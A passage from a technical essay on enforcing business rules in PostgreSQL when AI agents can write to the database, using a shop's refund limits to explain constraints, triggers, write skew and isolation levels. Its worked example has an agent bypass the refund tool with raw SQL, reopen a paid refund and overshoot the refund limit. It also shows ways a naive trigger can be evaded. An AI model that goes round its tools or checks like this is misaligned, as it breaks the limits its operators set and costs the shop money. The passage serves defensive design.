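A service can enforce rules that span several databases, its developers can use ordinary tests and deployment, and it can take account of information that the database never stores. For example, *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that gathers evidence from trusted sources about each call an agent proposes, then admits the call only if a formal policy permits it. The decision can depend on the agent's earlier actions, what the user has seen, or whether someone has authorised the step. A constraint on the refunds table cannot use this information unless another program records it in the database.

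The service must still guard its checks against simultaneous writes, as a database must. It is also one more component that has to stay up, because no one can write while it is down.

Enforcement must judge results as well as individual calls. Lin and colleagues point out that permissions for single tools can't describe what several tools do in combination. For example, the shop's refund and order tools can together break the refund limit. They conclude that only the storage layer can be the final point of enforcement, which goes further than their argument supports. Their argument rules out relying on a list of permitted tools, but a compulsory service that tests the resulting data before each commit would also catch the problem.

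Sometimes neither layer can stop every write. Kalumin and Deshpande give the example of a lakehouse, a large store of files that many separate programs update. If the programs have no common commit point, a monitor can follow their changes and raise an alarm, quarantine the data or start a repair, but it may not be able to prevent the write.

### What changes when the writer is an agent

The arguments for enforcing rules in the application assume, more or less openly, that people have reviewed all the code that writes to the database. This is the assumption that agents weaken most. The claim that end users can't bypass validations is true of a customer filling in a web form, but not of one talking to an agent that has a database connection and can act on the request by writing its own SQL.

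Rails also comes from a culture that trusts programmers. In *The Rails Doctrine*, Hansson defends a Ruby feature that lets programmers alter the language's built-in operations. Nothing stops them from misusing it, and the community relies on good sense, which it enforces "by convention, by nudges, and through education". Agents also respond to nudges, but Zhang and colleagues' airline tests showed that they don't do so reliably enough for a rule that must never fail. Conventions are even less reliable if nobody includes them in the prompt.

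In CedarDB's *Prompts Don't Enforce Business Rules. Databases Do* (2026), co-founder Lukas Vogel argues that checking permissions in the application worked when applications were deterministic, but no longer works now that agents compose their own queries. If an agent has access to the bottom of the stack, he says, "permissions have to live at the bottom of the stack". An agent that can call only a refund tool doesn't have that access, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

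Several of these sources have a stake in the designs they discuss. CedarDB sells a database, and so does Yugabyte, which Tolkachev cites as a defender of stored procedures within a single service. Marston's preference for portable rules suits a supplier whose package has to run on four products. Kalumin and Deshpande tested their own database extension, and the gateway researchers in the previous section also tested their own designs. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but a database company has little reason to dwell on the case for making all access go through a service above the database.

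Another reason to prefer constraints is that agents are more likely to see them. Tolkachev notes that an AI assistant often starts by reading the database's catalog, which lists the declared constraints. Rules in triggers, stored procedures or a Python library don't appear among them. An agent could still find the allowed statuses in a trigger's code if it had permission to read the code and thought to look. Kalumin and Deshpande's probe didn't compare declared rules with undeclared ones, so it doesn't show how much seeing the constraints helps. Even if an agent ignores a constraint, the database rejects any write that violates it.

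The other drawbacks remain. Moving a rule to another database product takes as much work whether people or agents do the writing, and a busy database has no more capacity than before. Borretti found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, usually wrote a correct constraint from a comment describing it, so drafting one now takes little effort. But someone still has to find the existing rows that break it, decide what to do with them and apply the change to a live table.

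### Five questions for each rule

Tolkachev decides where to put a rule by asking how widely it applies, how often it changes, how much work it takes to check and how many programs write to the tables. His detailed advice can conflict. He recommends the database for a rule whose violation would corrupt data and an application library for a rule that involves several rows, and the limit on refunds is both kinds of rule. Asking the questions in a fixed order, and considering possible damage early, helps settle such cases.

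1. **Can the database see everything the rule mentions?** If it can, it is a candidate to enforce the rule. If not, a person or another system has to establish the missing fact, and the database can at most check the record of it.
2. **How bad is one violation, and can anyone undo it?** Staff can correct a misspelt name tomorrow, but they may never recover money that has reached a customer's bank. For small, reversible errors, a check in the handler and a regular report may be enough.
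3. **How many write paths exist?** The count should include paths that nobody intended. If the agent has a tool like "run", or can find a password, the number has no limit. If there is truly one path, a check on that path is as good as one in the database.
4. **How often does the rule change?** A rule that changes weekly is a poor fit for the schema. Often, though, only a number in it changes. The shop could keep that number in a settings table, where authorised staff can update it without a migration, and let a trigger read it.
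5. **What does the check cost per write?** For a rule about one row, almost nothing. For a rule about many rows, the cost affects which mechanism to use, and if the database can't bear it, a compulsory service has to do the checking.

The first three answers mostly determine which layer should hold the rule, and the last two determine the form of the check. If a single violation would be serious and there are several write paths, a resource-intensive check is a reason to look for a more efficient mechanism rather than rely on handlers that some writers will avoid. Kalumin and Deshpande propose making the consequence of a violation another separate choice. In their design, a component called a constraint governor determines for each rule whether to check after every statement, at the end of the transaction or later, and whether to reject the change, quarantine it or only raise an alert.

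Lin and colleagues sort rules by two properties, which they call expressibility and criticality. They end up with three groups:

- Rules that people can state in ordinary language and whose violation is tolerable go to the model. In their factory, the model explains why an order is late.
- Critical rules that a database can declare go to the storage layer, such as the rule that one machine runs one operation at a time.
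- Critical logic that a database can't declare stays in tested code, which the agent calls as a tool. Their example is the scheduling solver.

This scheme is a good first sort, and criticality corresponds to the second question. But it leaves out how many write paths there are, how often the rule changes and what resources the check needs. The boundary between the last two groups is also unclear. Lin and colleagues count triggers as declarations, while Kalumin and Deshpande class them as procedural code, so the refund limit could belong in either group. Putting logic in a tool protects the data only if the agent can't write without calling that tool. In Lin and colleagues' design, the agent can reach the data only through its tool-calling part, which is therefore a compulsory checkpoint of the kind described above.

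The table applies the five questions to the shop, assuming its orders and refunds share one database and the agent can write to it in several ways.

| Rule | Where the binding check goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A refund has a positive amount and an existing order | Database constraints | The database sees both facts, the rule almost never changes and the check is very cheap. The handler can repeat it to give a clearer message. |
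| 2. One refund per request number | Database uniqueness constraint | Two simultaneous requests can both pass a search in the handler, and a duplicate costs money. The handler must reuse the same number when it retries. |
| 3. A paid refund never returns to draft | Database trigger | The database sees the row before and after the change. A migration or a manual correction could break the rule as easily as an agent. |
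| 4. Refunds never total more than was paid | Database, with protection against simultaneous writes | The refund tool and the order tool can both break it, and the loss may be permanent. The check costs more, but it concerns only one order's refunds. |
| 5. The amount comes from a return record | Database code that copies the amount from the record | The database holds the return record. It can't tell where the agent got a number, so it is safer not to accept one from the agent. |
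| 6. Whoever requested a refund does not approve it | Database constraint, with names from a trusted login | Comparing two names is cheap. The result is worthless if the agent can supply the names or everyone shares an account. |
| 7. The provider sends the money once | The service that calls the payment provider, with its help | The database can store one payment instruction but can't see whether the transfer happened. |
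| 8. The goods really were faulty | A person who inspects them | No stored value settles the question. The database can require an inspection record before payment. |

None of the eight rules is enforced only in the refund handler, partly because the shop chose rules it considers important and permanent. Suppose it also runs a one-month promotion that gives regular customers up to 60 days to return goods instead of 30. This rule will soon expire, and one late return accepted by mistake costs little, so the check belongs in the handler, where a developer can delete it when the promotion ends without changing the schema.

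## Declaring rules about rows, keys and allowed changes

The shop's rules 1 to 3 concern the amount, order, request number and previous status of one refund at a time. PostgreSQL can enforce rules 1 and 2 with declarations alone, but rule 3 needs a short trigger. The SQL below is for version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released on 19 November, though most of it also works in older versions.

```sql
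CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_no     bigint PRIMARY KEY,
    amount_paid  integer NOT NULL CHECK (amount_paid >= 0)
);

CREATE TABLE refunds (
    refund_no   bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    order_no    bigint NOT NULL
                CONSTRAINT refund_has_order REFERENCES orders,
    request_no  text NOT NULL
                CONSTRAINT one_refund_per_request UNIQUE,
    amount      integer NOT NULL
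                CONSTRAINT refund_is_positive CHECK (amount > 0),
    status      text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'draft'
                CONSTRAINT known_status
                CHECK (status IN ('draft', 'approved', 'paid'))
);

CREATE INDEX refunds_by_order ON refunds (order_no);
```

Amounts are whole numbers to keep the example short, though a real shop would count cents. The table also omits the columns for rules 5 and 6. Rule 1 requires `refund_is_positive`, `refund_has_order` and the NOT NULL constraints on both columns. Rule 2 requires `one_refund_per_request` and its NOT NULL constraint.

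PostgreSQL has five main kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it tests | When the test runs | What keeps it cheap | Error code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT NULL | The column has a value | As each row is written | It reads only the new row | 23502 |
| CHECK | A condition on the row is not false | As each row is written | It reads only the new row | 23514 |
| UNIQUE | No other row has the same key | As each row is written | A B-tree index, which PostgreSQL creates | 23505 |
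| FOREIGN KEY | The row it refers to exists | At the end of the statement | The index on the key it refers to | 23503 |
| EXCLUDE | No other row conflicts with this one | As each row is written | Usually a GiST index, which PostgreSQL creates | 23P01 |

If a write breaks any of these rules, the database returns an error and the whole statement has no effect. If an import inserts 10,000 refunds in one statement and one has a negative amount, PostgreSQL stores none of them. PostgreSQL checks NOT NULL constraints first, then CHECK constraints in alphabetical order by name, and stops at the first violation, so an agent that corrects one mistake may then get an error for another.

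### Missing values and the one-row limit

SQL marks a missing value as null, and the result of comparing anything with null is unknown rather than true or false. A CHECK rejects a row only if its condition is false, so without the NOT NULL, `refund_is_positive` would accept a refund with no amount. The *Constraints* chapter of PostgreSQL's manual advises marking most columns NOT NULL.

The trap is harder to see when a condition compares two columns. Suppose the shop adds the two names that rule 6 needs and declares `CHECK (approved_by <> requested_by)`. That accepts an approved refund with no approver. A better version says when the name may be missing:

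```sql
CHECK (status = 'draft'
       OR (approved_by IS NOT NULL AND approved_by <> requested_by))
```

This works if `requested_by` is itself NOT NULL. Otherwise a missing requester makes the result unknown again.

PostgreSQL's CHECK is also meant for one row at a time. It doesn't allow a subquery inside the condition, but a programmer can hide one in a function that, for instance, adds up the refunds on an order. PostgreSQL assumes that the result depends only on the row in question, so it runs the check only when someone inserts or updates that row. The check may appear to work in simple tests, but if the order tool lowers the amount paid, no refund row changes and the check doesn't run. Restoring a backup can also fail, even when the data is consistent, because the rows may load in an order that breaks the condition partway through.

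Changing the function causes a similar problem. If a function caps refunds at 500 and somebody lowers the cap to 200, PostgreSQL won't flag existing refunds of 300. The manual's remedy is to drop the constraint, change the function and add the constraint again, which makes PostgreSQL recheck every row.

### Keys and references

PostgreSQL enforces a UNIQUE constraint by looking up the new key in an index, so the check stays fast as the table grows. The constraint also holds when two writers insert the same key at once.

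By default, a unique constraint doesn't treat two nulls as equal. If the shop had left out `NOT NULL` on `request_no`, an agent that omitted the number could have inserted the same refund any number of times. This follows the 1999 SQL standard, in which a unique constraint forbids two rows with the same non-null values, according to SQL-99's *SQL Constraint and Assertion*. SQL Server, however, allows only one null, as does PostgreSQL if the constraint is declared `UNIQUE NULLS NOT DISTINCT`.

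Some uniqueness rules apply only to part of a table. If the shop wanted at most one draft refund per order, it would need a partial unique index, since a UNIQUE constraint can't have a condition:

```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX one_draft_per_order
    ON refunds (order_no) WHERE status = 'draft';
```

The constraint on request numbers is only as good as the numbers. An agent that makes up a new number for each retry gets a new refund each time. A handler that reuses the number can take advantage of a feature that PostgreSQL (2026) added in version 19:

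```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, amount)
VALUES (1001, 'R-17', 60)
ON CONFLICT (request_no) DO SELECT
RETURNING refund_no, order_no, amount, status;
```

The first call inserts the refund and returns it. A repeated call returns the existing row instead of an error. The handler should still compare the returned order and amount with those it requested, in case the agent reused an old number for a different refund.

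A foreign key such as `refund_has_order` makes PostgreSQL reject a new refund that has no matching order, and reject the deletion of an order that a refund still refers to. PostgreSQL enforces this with triggers that it adds to the tables itself (Eisentraut, 2025, *Add support for NOT ENFORCED in foreign key constraints*). A refund with a null order number would escape the check, so that column is also declared `NOT NULL`. The orders table already has an index on the order number, because a foreign key must refer to a unique key. PostgreSQL doesn't automatically index the order number in the refunds table, so without the `refunds_by_order` index, every deletion of an order would scan all the refunds.

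The declaration also determines what happens when someone deletes an order that has refunds. The default, NO ACTION, produces an error if the references are still there when the check runs. RESTRICT is stricter and doesn't allow the check to wait until later in the transaction. SET NULL tries to clear the reference, which would fail here because the column is NOT NULL. CASCADE deletes the refunds along with the order.

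CASCADE is the dangerous choice when an agent can delete rows. Suppose orders refer to customers and refunds refer to orders, both with CASCADE. An agent removing duplicate customer records deletes one customer, and PostgreSQL also deletes that customer's 40 orders and all their refunds. The reply shows one deleted row, because it counts only rows from the table named in the statement. The agent doesn't need permission to delete refunds, because PostgreSQL carries out the cascade with the rights of the table's owner. The delete violates no constraint, because the remaining data is consistent. The manual suggests CASCADE for rows that are components of another row, such as the lines of an order. A refund is a financial record in its own right, so the default suits it better.

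### Declarations that enforce nothing

A constraint can appear in the schema without being enforced. Since version 18 of PostgreSQL, users can mark a CHECK or foreign key constraint NOT ENFORCED. The CREATE TABLE reference page suggests using this to document rules that take too long to check, which the application must then satisfy. Version 19 also lets a table's owner turn enforcement of an existing CHECK constraint off and on, which version 18 allowed only for foreign keys.

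NOT VALID sounds similar but is much safer. EnterpriseDB's *The Subtle Shift* explains that a NOT VALID constraint ignores existing rows but applies to new data, which helps when adding a rule to a large table. A query shows the state of each constraint:

```sql
SELECT conname, conenforced, convalidated
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE conrelid = 'refunds'::regclass;
```

Other databases accept some rules without always enforcing them. Apache Cloudberry, a data warehouse based on PostgreSQL, accepts foreign keys but doesn't enforce them, according to its *SET CONSTRAINTS* documentation. SQLite normally enforces them only on connections that have turned enforcement on, so an agent that doesn't know about the setting can write a script that bypasses them. MySQL accepted CHECK constraints but ignored them until version 8.0.16, in 2019. Trying a write that breaks a declared rule is a way to check whether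 the database enforces it.

### Bookings that must not overlap

Some conflicts between rows are not a matter of equal keys. Say the warehouse has several benches where staff examine returned goods, and each bench takes one booking at a time. A booking from 10:00 to 11:00 conflicts with one from 10:30 to 11:30, although no value in the two rows is the same. An exclusion constraint can express this:

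```sql
CREATE EXTENSION btree_gist;

CREATE TABLE bookings (
    booking_no  bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    bench       integer NOT NULL,
    period      tstzrange NOT NULL CHECK (NOT isempty(period)),
    cancelled   boolean NOT NULL DEFAULT false,
    CONSTRAINT one_booking_per_bench
        EXCLUDE USING gist (bench WITH =, period WITH &&)
        WHERE (NOT cancelled)
        DEFERRABLE INITIALLY IMMEDIATE
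);
```

The type `tstzrange` holds a start and an end time, and the operator `&&` tests whether two ranges overlap. PostgreSQL rejects a booking if another row has the same bench and an overlapping period. The WHERE clause leaves cancelled bookings out of this check. A range normally includes its start but not its end, so a booking can begin at 11:00 if the previous one ends at 11:00.

If the bench or the whole period were null, the comparison would be unknown and the booking would not conflict with any other. An empty range also overlaps nothing, so the table has a CHECK against it. PostgreSQL treats a range with no end time as lasting forever, so a booking with one blocks the bench from its start time onward.

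A GiST index keeps the check fast by finding overlapping ranges without reading every booking. The btree_gist extension lets the same index compare bench numbers, so the guarantee depends on the extension's code, which has had faults. According to the release notes for PostgreSQL 19, btree_gist indexes on network addresses could omit rows they should return. An exclusion constraint on address ranges that used such an index could have missed a conflict. The fault doesn't concern bench numbers, but PostgreSQL's August 2026 update also listed btree_gist among three areas where users might have to take extra steps after installing the update.

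Exclusion constraints are specific to PostgreSQL. *What You Should Know About Constraints in PostgreSQL*, a 2025 PostgreSQL Europe conference talk, describes a shorter form that version 18 added for the common case. `UNIQUE (bench, period WITHOUT OVERLAPS)` behaves like the constraint above and rejects empty ranges by itself, but it can't ignore cancelled bookings. A foreign key can reference such a key using `PERIOD`. The shop could then require a bench to be in service for a whole booking, even if the booking spans two consecutive service records.

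### A rule about change

A trigger can enforce rule 3, that a paid refund never returns to draft, because it can compare a row with its earlier version, which the constraints so far don't do.

The obvious trigger would reject a change from "paid" to "draft". An agent could get past it with two updates, first from "paid" to "approved" and then from "approved" to "draft". Deleting the refund and inserting it again as a draft would work too. The trigger therefore has to stop a paid refund from leaving that status in any way:

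```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_unpaying() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund % has already been paid', OLD.refund_no;
END
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER paid_stays_paid
    AFTER UPDATE ON refunds FOR EACH ROW
    WHEN (OLD.status = 'paid' AND NEW.status <> 'paid')
    EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_unpaying();

CREATE TRIGGER paid_is_not_deleted
    AFTER DELETE ON refunds FOR EACH ROW
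    WHEN (OLD.status = 'paid')
    EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_unpaying();
```

OLD is the row before the change and NEW is the row after it. If the function raises an exception, PostgreSQL undoes the whole statement. The trigger runs after the update because triggers that run before it can still alter the row. Triggers of the same kind fire in alphabetical order by name, as Postgres Pro's *CREATE TRIGGER* explains, so an earlier check could pass and a trigger with a later name could then change the status. The trigger also fires on every update. The syntax in PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* can limit it to statements that set the status column, but then it would miss a status that another trigger had changed.

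Creating these triggers doesn't check the rows already in the table. They don't fire on TRUNCATE, which empties a table in one step, so the agent's account shouldn't have permission to use it. They also allow an update that lowers a paid refund from 60 to 10. A shop that wants to freeze paid refunds completely can shorten the first condition to `OLD.status = 'paid'`.

The alternative is a history table, to which programs can only add rows. The refunds table then has no status column. Each step in a refund's life is a row of its own, with 1 for draft, 2 for approved and 3 for paid:

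```sql
CREATE TABLE refund_steps (
    refund_no    bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES refunds,
    step         integer NOT NULL CHECK (step IN (1, 2, 3)),
    previous     integer GENERATED ALWAYS AS (NULLIF(step - 1, 0)) STORED,
    recorded_at  timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now(),
    PRIMARY KEY (refund_no, step),
    FOREIGN KEY (refund_no, previous)
        REFERENCES refund_steps (refund_no, step)
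);
```

The current status is the highest step. It can't go down as long as the accounts that write to the table may insert rows but not update or delete them. PostgreSQL computes `previous` itself, and the second foreign key requires the previous step to exist already. The first step has no predecessor, so its `previous` is null and the foreign key accepts the row, which is what the designer wants here.

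The history table needs no trigger and records when each change happened. It stops a refund from becoming paid without an approval, whereas the trigger version lets an agent insert a refund whose status is already "paid". But the history table is stricter than rule 3, because it also prevents an approved refund from returning to draft for correction, and it requires every program that reads the status to look for the latest step. For an existing table that many programs read, the trigger is the smaller change.

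### Checking at commit

Some valid changes pass through an invalid state. Suppose bookings 11 and 12 are for the same hour on benches 1 and 2, and staff want to swap them. Moving either one first puts two bookings on one bench, and PostgreSQL would normally reject it. The constraint on bookings is DEFERRABLE, so a transaction can postpone the check until it commits:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET CONSTRAINTS one_booking_per_bench DEFERRED;
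UPDATE bookings SET bench = 2 WHERE booking_no = 11;
UPDATE bookings SET bench = 1 WHERE booking_no = 12;
COMMIT;
```

If the second update is missing, the commit fails and booking 11 stays where it was, so an agent can't use deferral to get around the rule. Both updates have to be in one transaction, so an agent whose tool commits each statement separately can't make the swap this way. The tool also has to wait for the commit's result before it reports success, because both updates will appear to have worked even if the commit then fails.

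An import that loads refunds before their orders also needs deferred checks, as does adding two rows that refer to each other. Moving every booking on a bench by an hour in a single statement needs a deferrable constraint, but not a deferred check. PostgreSQL checks an ordinary unique or exclusion constraint row by row, so the statement can fail if the first booking it moves overlaps one it hasn't moved yet. It checks a deferrable constraint at the end of each statement, unless the transaction postpones the check further, as PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* describes.

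Only unique keys, primary keys, foreign keys and exclusion constraints can be deferrable. NOT NULL and CHECK always apply immediately, so an agent can't store a refund without an amount and fill it in later in the transaction. Making every key deferrable would be a mistake, because checking uniqueness at the end of a statement can be much slower, a foreign key can't refer to a deferrable key, and ON CONFLICT can't use one. The handler's safe retry depends on ON CONFLICT, so `one_refund_per_request` should stay non-deferrable.

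### An agent that skips the refund tool

Suppose a customer paid 100 for order 1001 and has received one refund of 60, which has refund number 1, request number R-17 and the status "paid". The customer complains about a second item. The agent has the general tool "run" and writes its own SQL instead of calling the refund tool. Over the course of the task it sends four bad writes:

| Statement | What went wrong | What stops it |
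|---|---|---|
| `INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, amount) VALUES (1001, 'R-18', -40)` | The agent recorded money going out as a negative number | `refund_is_positive` |
| `INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, amount) VALUES (1010, 'R-18', 40)` | It mistyped the order number, and there is no order 1010 | `refund_has_order` |
| `INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, amount) VALUES (1001, 'R-17', 60)` | It repeated the earlier request, having seen no reply to it | `one_refund_per_request` |
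| `UPDATE refunds SET status = 'draft' WHERE refund_no = 1` | It tried to reopen the paid refund in order to raise the amount | The trigger `paid_stays_paid` |

The foreign key blocks the second write partly by luck. If order 1010 had existed, the refund would have passed the check and the money would have gone to another customer.

The agent then sends a fifth write:

```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, amount)
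VALUES (1001, 'R-19', 50);
```

PostgreSQL accepts the refund because the amount is positive, the order exists, the request number is new and no paid refund changes. The shop has now agreed to refund 110 on an order of 100, which breaks rule 4.

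## Enforcing rules that span many rows while others are writing

To reject the agent's fifth write, the database has to add up all the refunds on the order. A trigger can do that:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION check_refund_total() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
    IF (SELECT sum(amount) FROM refunds WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no)
     > (SELECT amount_paid FROM orders WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no)
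    THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'refunds on order % exceed the amount paid',
            NEW.order_no;
    END IF;
    RETURN NULL;
END
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER refunds_within_payment
    AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE ON refunds
    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_refund_total();

CREATE TRIGGER payment_covers_refunds
    AFTER UPDATE ON orders
    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_refund_total();
```

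The second trigger is there because the order tool can break rule 4 by lowering the amount paid. These triggers enforce the rule if transactions run one at a time, but they can fail when two transactions run at once.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose a customer paid 10,000 cents for order 1002 and complains in two chat windows. A different agent answers in each window, and each agent refunds 6,000 cents at the same moment.

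| Step | Agent A's transaction | Agent B's transaction | Committed refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inserts a refund of 6,000 | | 0 |
| 2 | The trigger adds up 6,000 and accepts it | | 0 |
| 3 | | Inserts a refund of 6,000 | 0 |
| 4 | | The trigger adds up 6,000 and accepts it | 0 |
| 5 | Commits | | 6,000 |
| 6 | | Commits | 12,000 |

This is write skew, in which two simultaneous transactions each pass a check but together break the rule. The cause is the isolation level, the setting that controls how much simultaneous transactions can affect one another. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, the default level is Read Committed, where a query reads only its own transaction's changes and what other transactions committed before the query began. At step 4, A's refund is still uncommitted, so B's total leaves it out. PostgreSQL doesn't run the trigger again at step 6.

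A check in the refund handler fails in the same way, and the gap between the check and the insert can be much longer. If the agent looks up the total with one tool and requests the refund with another, the model may take several seconds between the two calls. Putting the check and the insert in one statement shortens the gap but doesn't close it. In Kalumin and Deshpande's probe, 40 of the 60 responses did this when the prompt stated the rules. Deferring the trigger until commit doesn't close the gap either, because two transactions can reach commit at the same time.

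The next level up, Repeatable Read, doesn't help either. It gives a transaction one fixed snapshot of the data throughout, so B would still not see A's refund even after A had committed. The PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* page shows how someone could exploit this. A bank lets a customer withdraw up to the total of all their accounts. The customer has two accounts with $500 each and requests $900 from each at the same time. Each transaction reads a total of $1,000, so both withdrawals succeed.

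### The same gap in Rails applications

*Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2015) examined how web developers protect such rules in 67 open-source Rails applications. The applications had 1,957 tables but used only 259 transactions, and just six applications used locks. Developers relied on validations and on associations, which work like foreign keys but run in the application. Validations were 13.6 times as common as transactions, and associations were 24.2 times as common.

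Rails wraps each validation and the save that follows it in a database transaction. But the researchers found no application that had changed the default isolation level, so these transactions don't prevent write skew.

*Feral Concurrency Control* tested an application with a uniqueness validation, which searches for an existing record before saving a new one, using between 1 and 64 Rails processes. In a workload designed to cause collisions, the validation cut the number of duplicates by about a factor of ten, but around 700 remained. A unique constraint in the database would have prevented all of them. In a second test, which broke associations, one process deleted a record and everything that belonged to it while others could keep adding rows that referred to it, with no upper limit on how many would be left without a parent.

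Validations made no such mistakes when only one process was running, and the researchers accept that they may be good enough for many applications with little simultaneous traffic. A shop with a few refunds an hour might never see write skew. Agents could make collisions more likely, for instance if a program gets no reply from one agent and starts a second on the same complaint. The study predates such agents, so it didn't test this.

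### A test for which rules are at risk

Many rules need no protection against simultaneous writes. Bailis and colleagues had published a test for this in their earlier paper on coordination, which they call invariant confluence. It works as follows:

1. Start from a state in which the rule holds.
2. Give two writers separate copies of the data. Each makes changes and checks the rule on its own copy only.
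3. Merge the two copies, keeping what both writers did.
4. If the merged data satisfies the rule in every possible case, the writers never need to wait for each other.

The notation s ⊔ t means the result of merging states s and t. The operations pass if I(s ⊔ t) is true for every s and t that the writers can reach from a common starting state, going only through states where I is true. The copies are conceptual. On a single server, each transaction's view of the data serves as one.

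The rule that refunds must be positive passes, because any negative refund in the merged table would have come from one of the two copies, and the check on that copy would have rejected it. The limit on total refunds fails, because each copy can legally reach 6,000, which makes the merged total 12,000.

Bailis and colleagues proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. If a rule and a set of operations pass, some system can enforce the rule without making writers coordinate. If they fail, no system can do so while also answering every request and eventually bringing the copies together. The result depends on the operations as much as on the rule:

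| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The amount is positive | Any | Yes |
| 1. The order exists | Adding refunds | Yes |
| 1. The order exists | Deleting orders while others add refunds | No |
| 2. One refund per request number | Adding a refund with a given number | No |
| 2. One refund per request number | Deleting refunds | Yes |
| 4. Refunds never total more than was paid | Adding refunds | No |
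| 4. Refunds never total more than was paid | Deleting refunds or raising the amount paid | Yes |

The database can safely keep values unique if it chooses them itself, because each server can use its own range of numbers. This doesn't work for request numbers, which must stay the same when an agent repeats a request.

In the Rails applications, 86.9% of the uses of built-in validations were safe when records were only being added, but only 36.6% were safe when records could also be deleted. One reason is that the most popular validation, which requires something to be present, is safe under insertion but not if another process can delete the record it depends on. So most of the checks developers write would hold under simultaneous inserts at any isolation level, and only the rest need one of the remedies below.

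PostgreSQL's unique constraints and foreign keys already coordinate writers for rules 1 and 2, but the shop has to arrange coordination for rule 4. The drawback is that writers to the same data must take turns. Bailis and colleagues estimate that one server can still handle tens to hundreds of thousands of conflicting transactions per second on each item. If every transaction needs agreement between Virginia and Oregon, the limit is about 12 per second. Even 12 per second is plenty for the refunds on a single order, provided that refunds on different orders don't wait for each other.

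Coordinating only the step that needs it also helps. In TPC-C, a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, ten of the twelve rules passed the test. The other two required order numbers to be sequential. The researchers' prototype gave each order a temporary number and made writers take turns only when assigning the final one, just before commit. It processed 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the best earlier result.

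### Serializable transactions

PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, Serializable, guarantees that committed transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. The triggers above can stay as they are.

With the two refunds, both agents' inserts go ahead without waiting. PostgreSQL tracks what each transaction has read and detects that each added a row missing from the other's total. Running the transactions one after the other could not have produced this result, because whichever ran second would have computed a total of 12,000. A commits first and keeps its refund. When B tries to commit, PostgreSQL rolls it back with error 40001, a serialization failure.

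That error doesn't mention refunds. The program has to run B's whole transaction again, including any reads its decision relied on. The second time, the trigger gets a total of 12,000 and returns the real reason. A short loop in the tool handler should retry the transaction, rather than the model, which could take the first error to mean that refunds are broken. The agent also shouldn't tell the customer anything it read in a transaction until that transaction commits.

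Serializable isolation adds no waiting, but PostgreSQL has to monitor reads, and transactions it rejects have to be retried. It can also reject harmless transactions. If the query for the total scans the whole refunds table, PostgreSQL treats the transaction as having read every refund, so it may conflict with refunds on unrelated orders. The `refunds_by_order` index makes this less likely, though PostgreSQL may still scan the whole table if it is small.

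The guarantee covers only transactions that use this level. If B runs at Read Committed, PostgreSQL doesn't monitor it, and both refunds can commit. An administrator can make Serializable the default, but any session can choose another level for itself. PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level* therefore suggests having triggers check the level. The shop can add this at the start of `check_refund_total`:

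```sql
IF current_setting('transaction_isolation') <> 'serializable' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'this change needs a serializable transaction';
END IF;
```

The database then rejects any writer that ignores the convention, but this means every existing import, script and tool that adds refunds or updates orders must set the level and handle retries.

### A lock on the order

A second approach is to make transactions that refund the same order take turns. The trigger function can begin by locking the order's row:

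```sql
PERFORM 1 FROM orders
WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no FOR NO KEY UPDATE;
```

A's trigger gets the lock, and B's trigger waits for it. When A commits, B's trigger continues with a new query that includes A's refund. The total comes to 12,000, so the trigger rejects B's refund. Refunds on other orders don't have to wait. The better-known FOR UPDATE is a poor choice here because it could cause a deadlock. By the time the trigger runs, the foreign key check has already given each agent a weak shared lock on the order, and each could wait for the other to release it.

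B waits until A's transaction ends. If A's tool inserts the refund and leaves the transaction open while the model writes its next request, B could wait many seconds. The handler should insert the refund as late as it can and commit immediately. PostgreSQL's `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` setting can also disconnect sessions that sit idle in a transaction.

If application code takes the lock instead, a script that inserts a refund directly bypasses both the lock and the check. A trigger takes the lock on every insert, but B can still miss A's refund if B runs at Repeatable Read. B's snapshot dates from before it began to wait, so when A commits and B gets the lock, B adds up the refunds without A's. The general remedy in PostgreSQL's manual is to change the row instead of only locking it. At Repeatable Read, PostgreSQL rolls back a transaction that tries to change a row that another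 transaction has changed since its snapshot.

### A running total on the order

The next remedy changes the order's row as part of the design. It stores the sum of an order's refunds next to the amount paid:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
    ADD COLUMN refunded integer NOT NULL DEFAULT 0,
    ADD CONSTRAINT refunded_within_paid
        CHECK (refunded <= amount_paid);

CREATE FUNCTION keep_refund_total() RETURNS trigger
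LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
    IF TG_OP <> 'INSERT' THEN
        UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded - OLD.amount
        WHERE order_no = OLD.order_no;
    END IF;
    IF TG_OP <> 'DELETE' THEN
        UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + NEW.amount
        WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no;
    END IF;
    RETURN NULL;
END
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER refund_total
    AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON refunds
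    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION keep_refund_total();
```

This replaces both earlier triggers. It turns a rule about many rows into a rule about one row, which an ordinary CHECK constraint can enforce.

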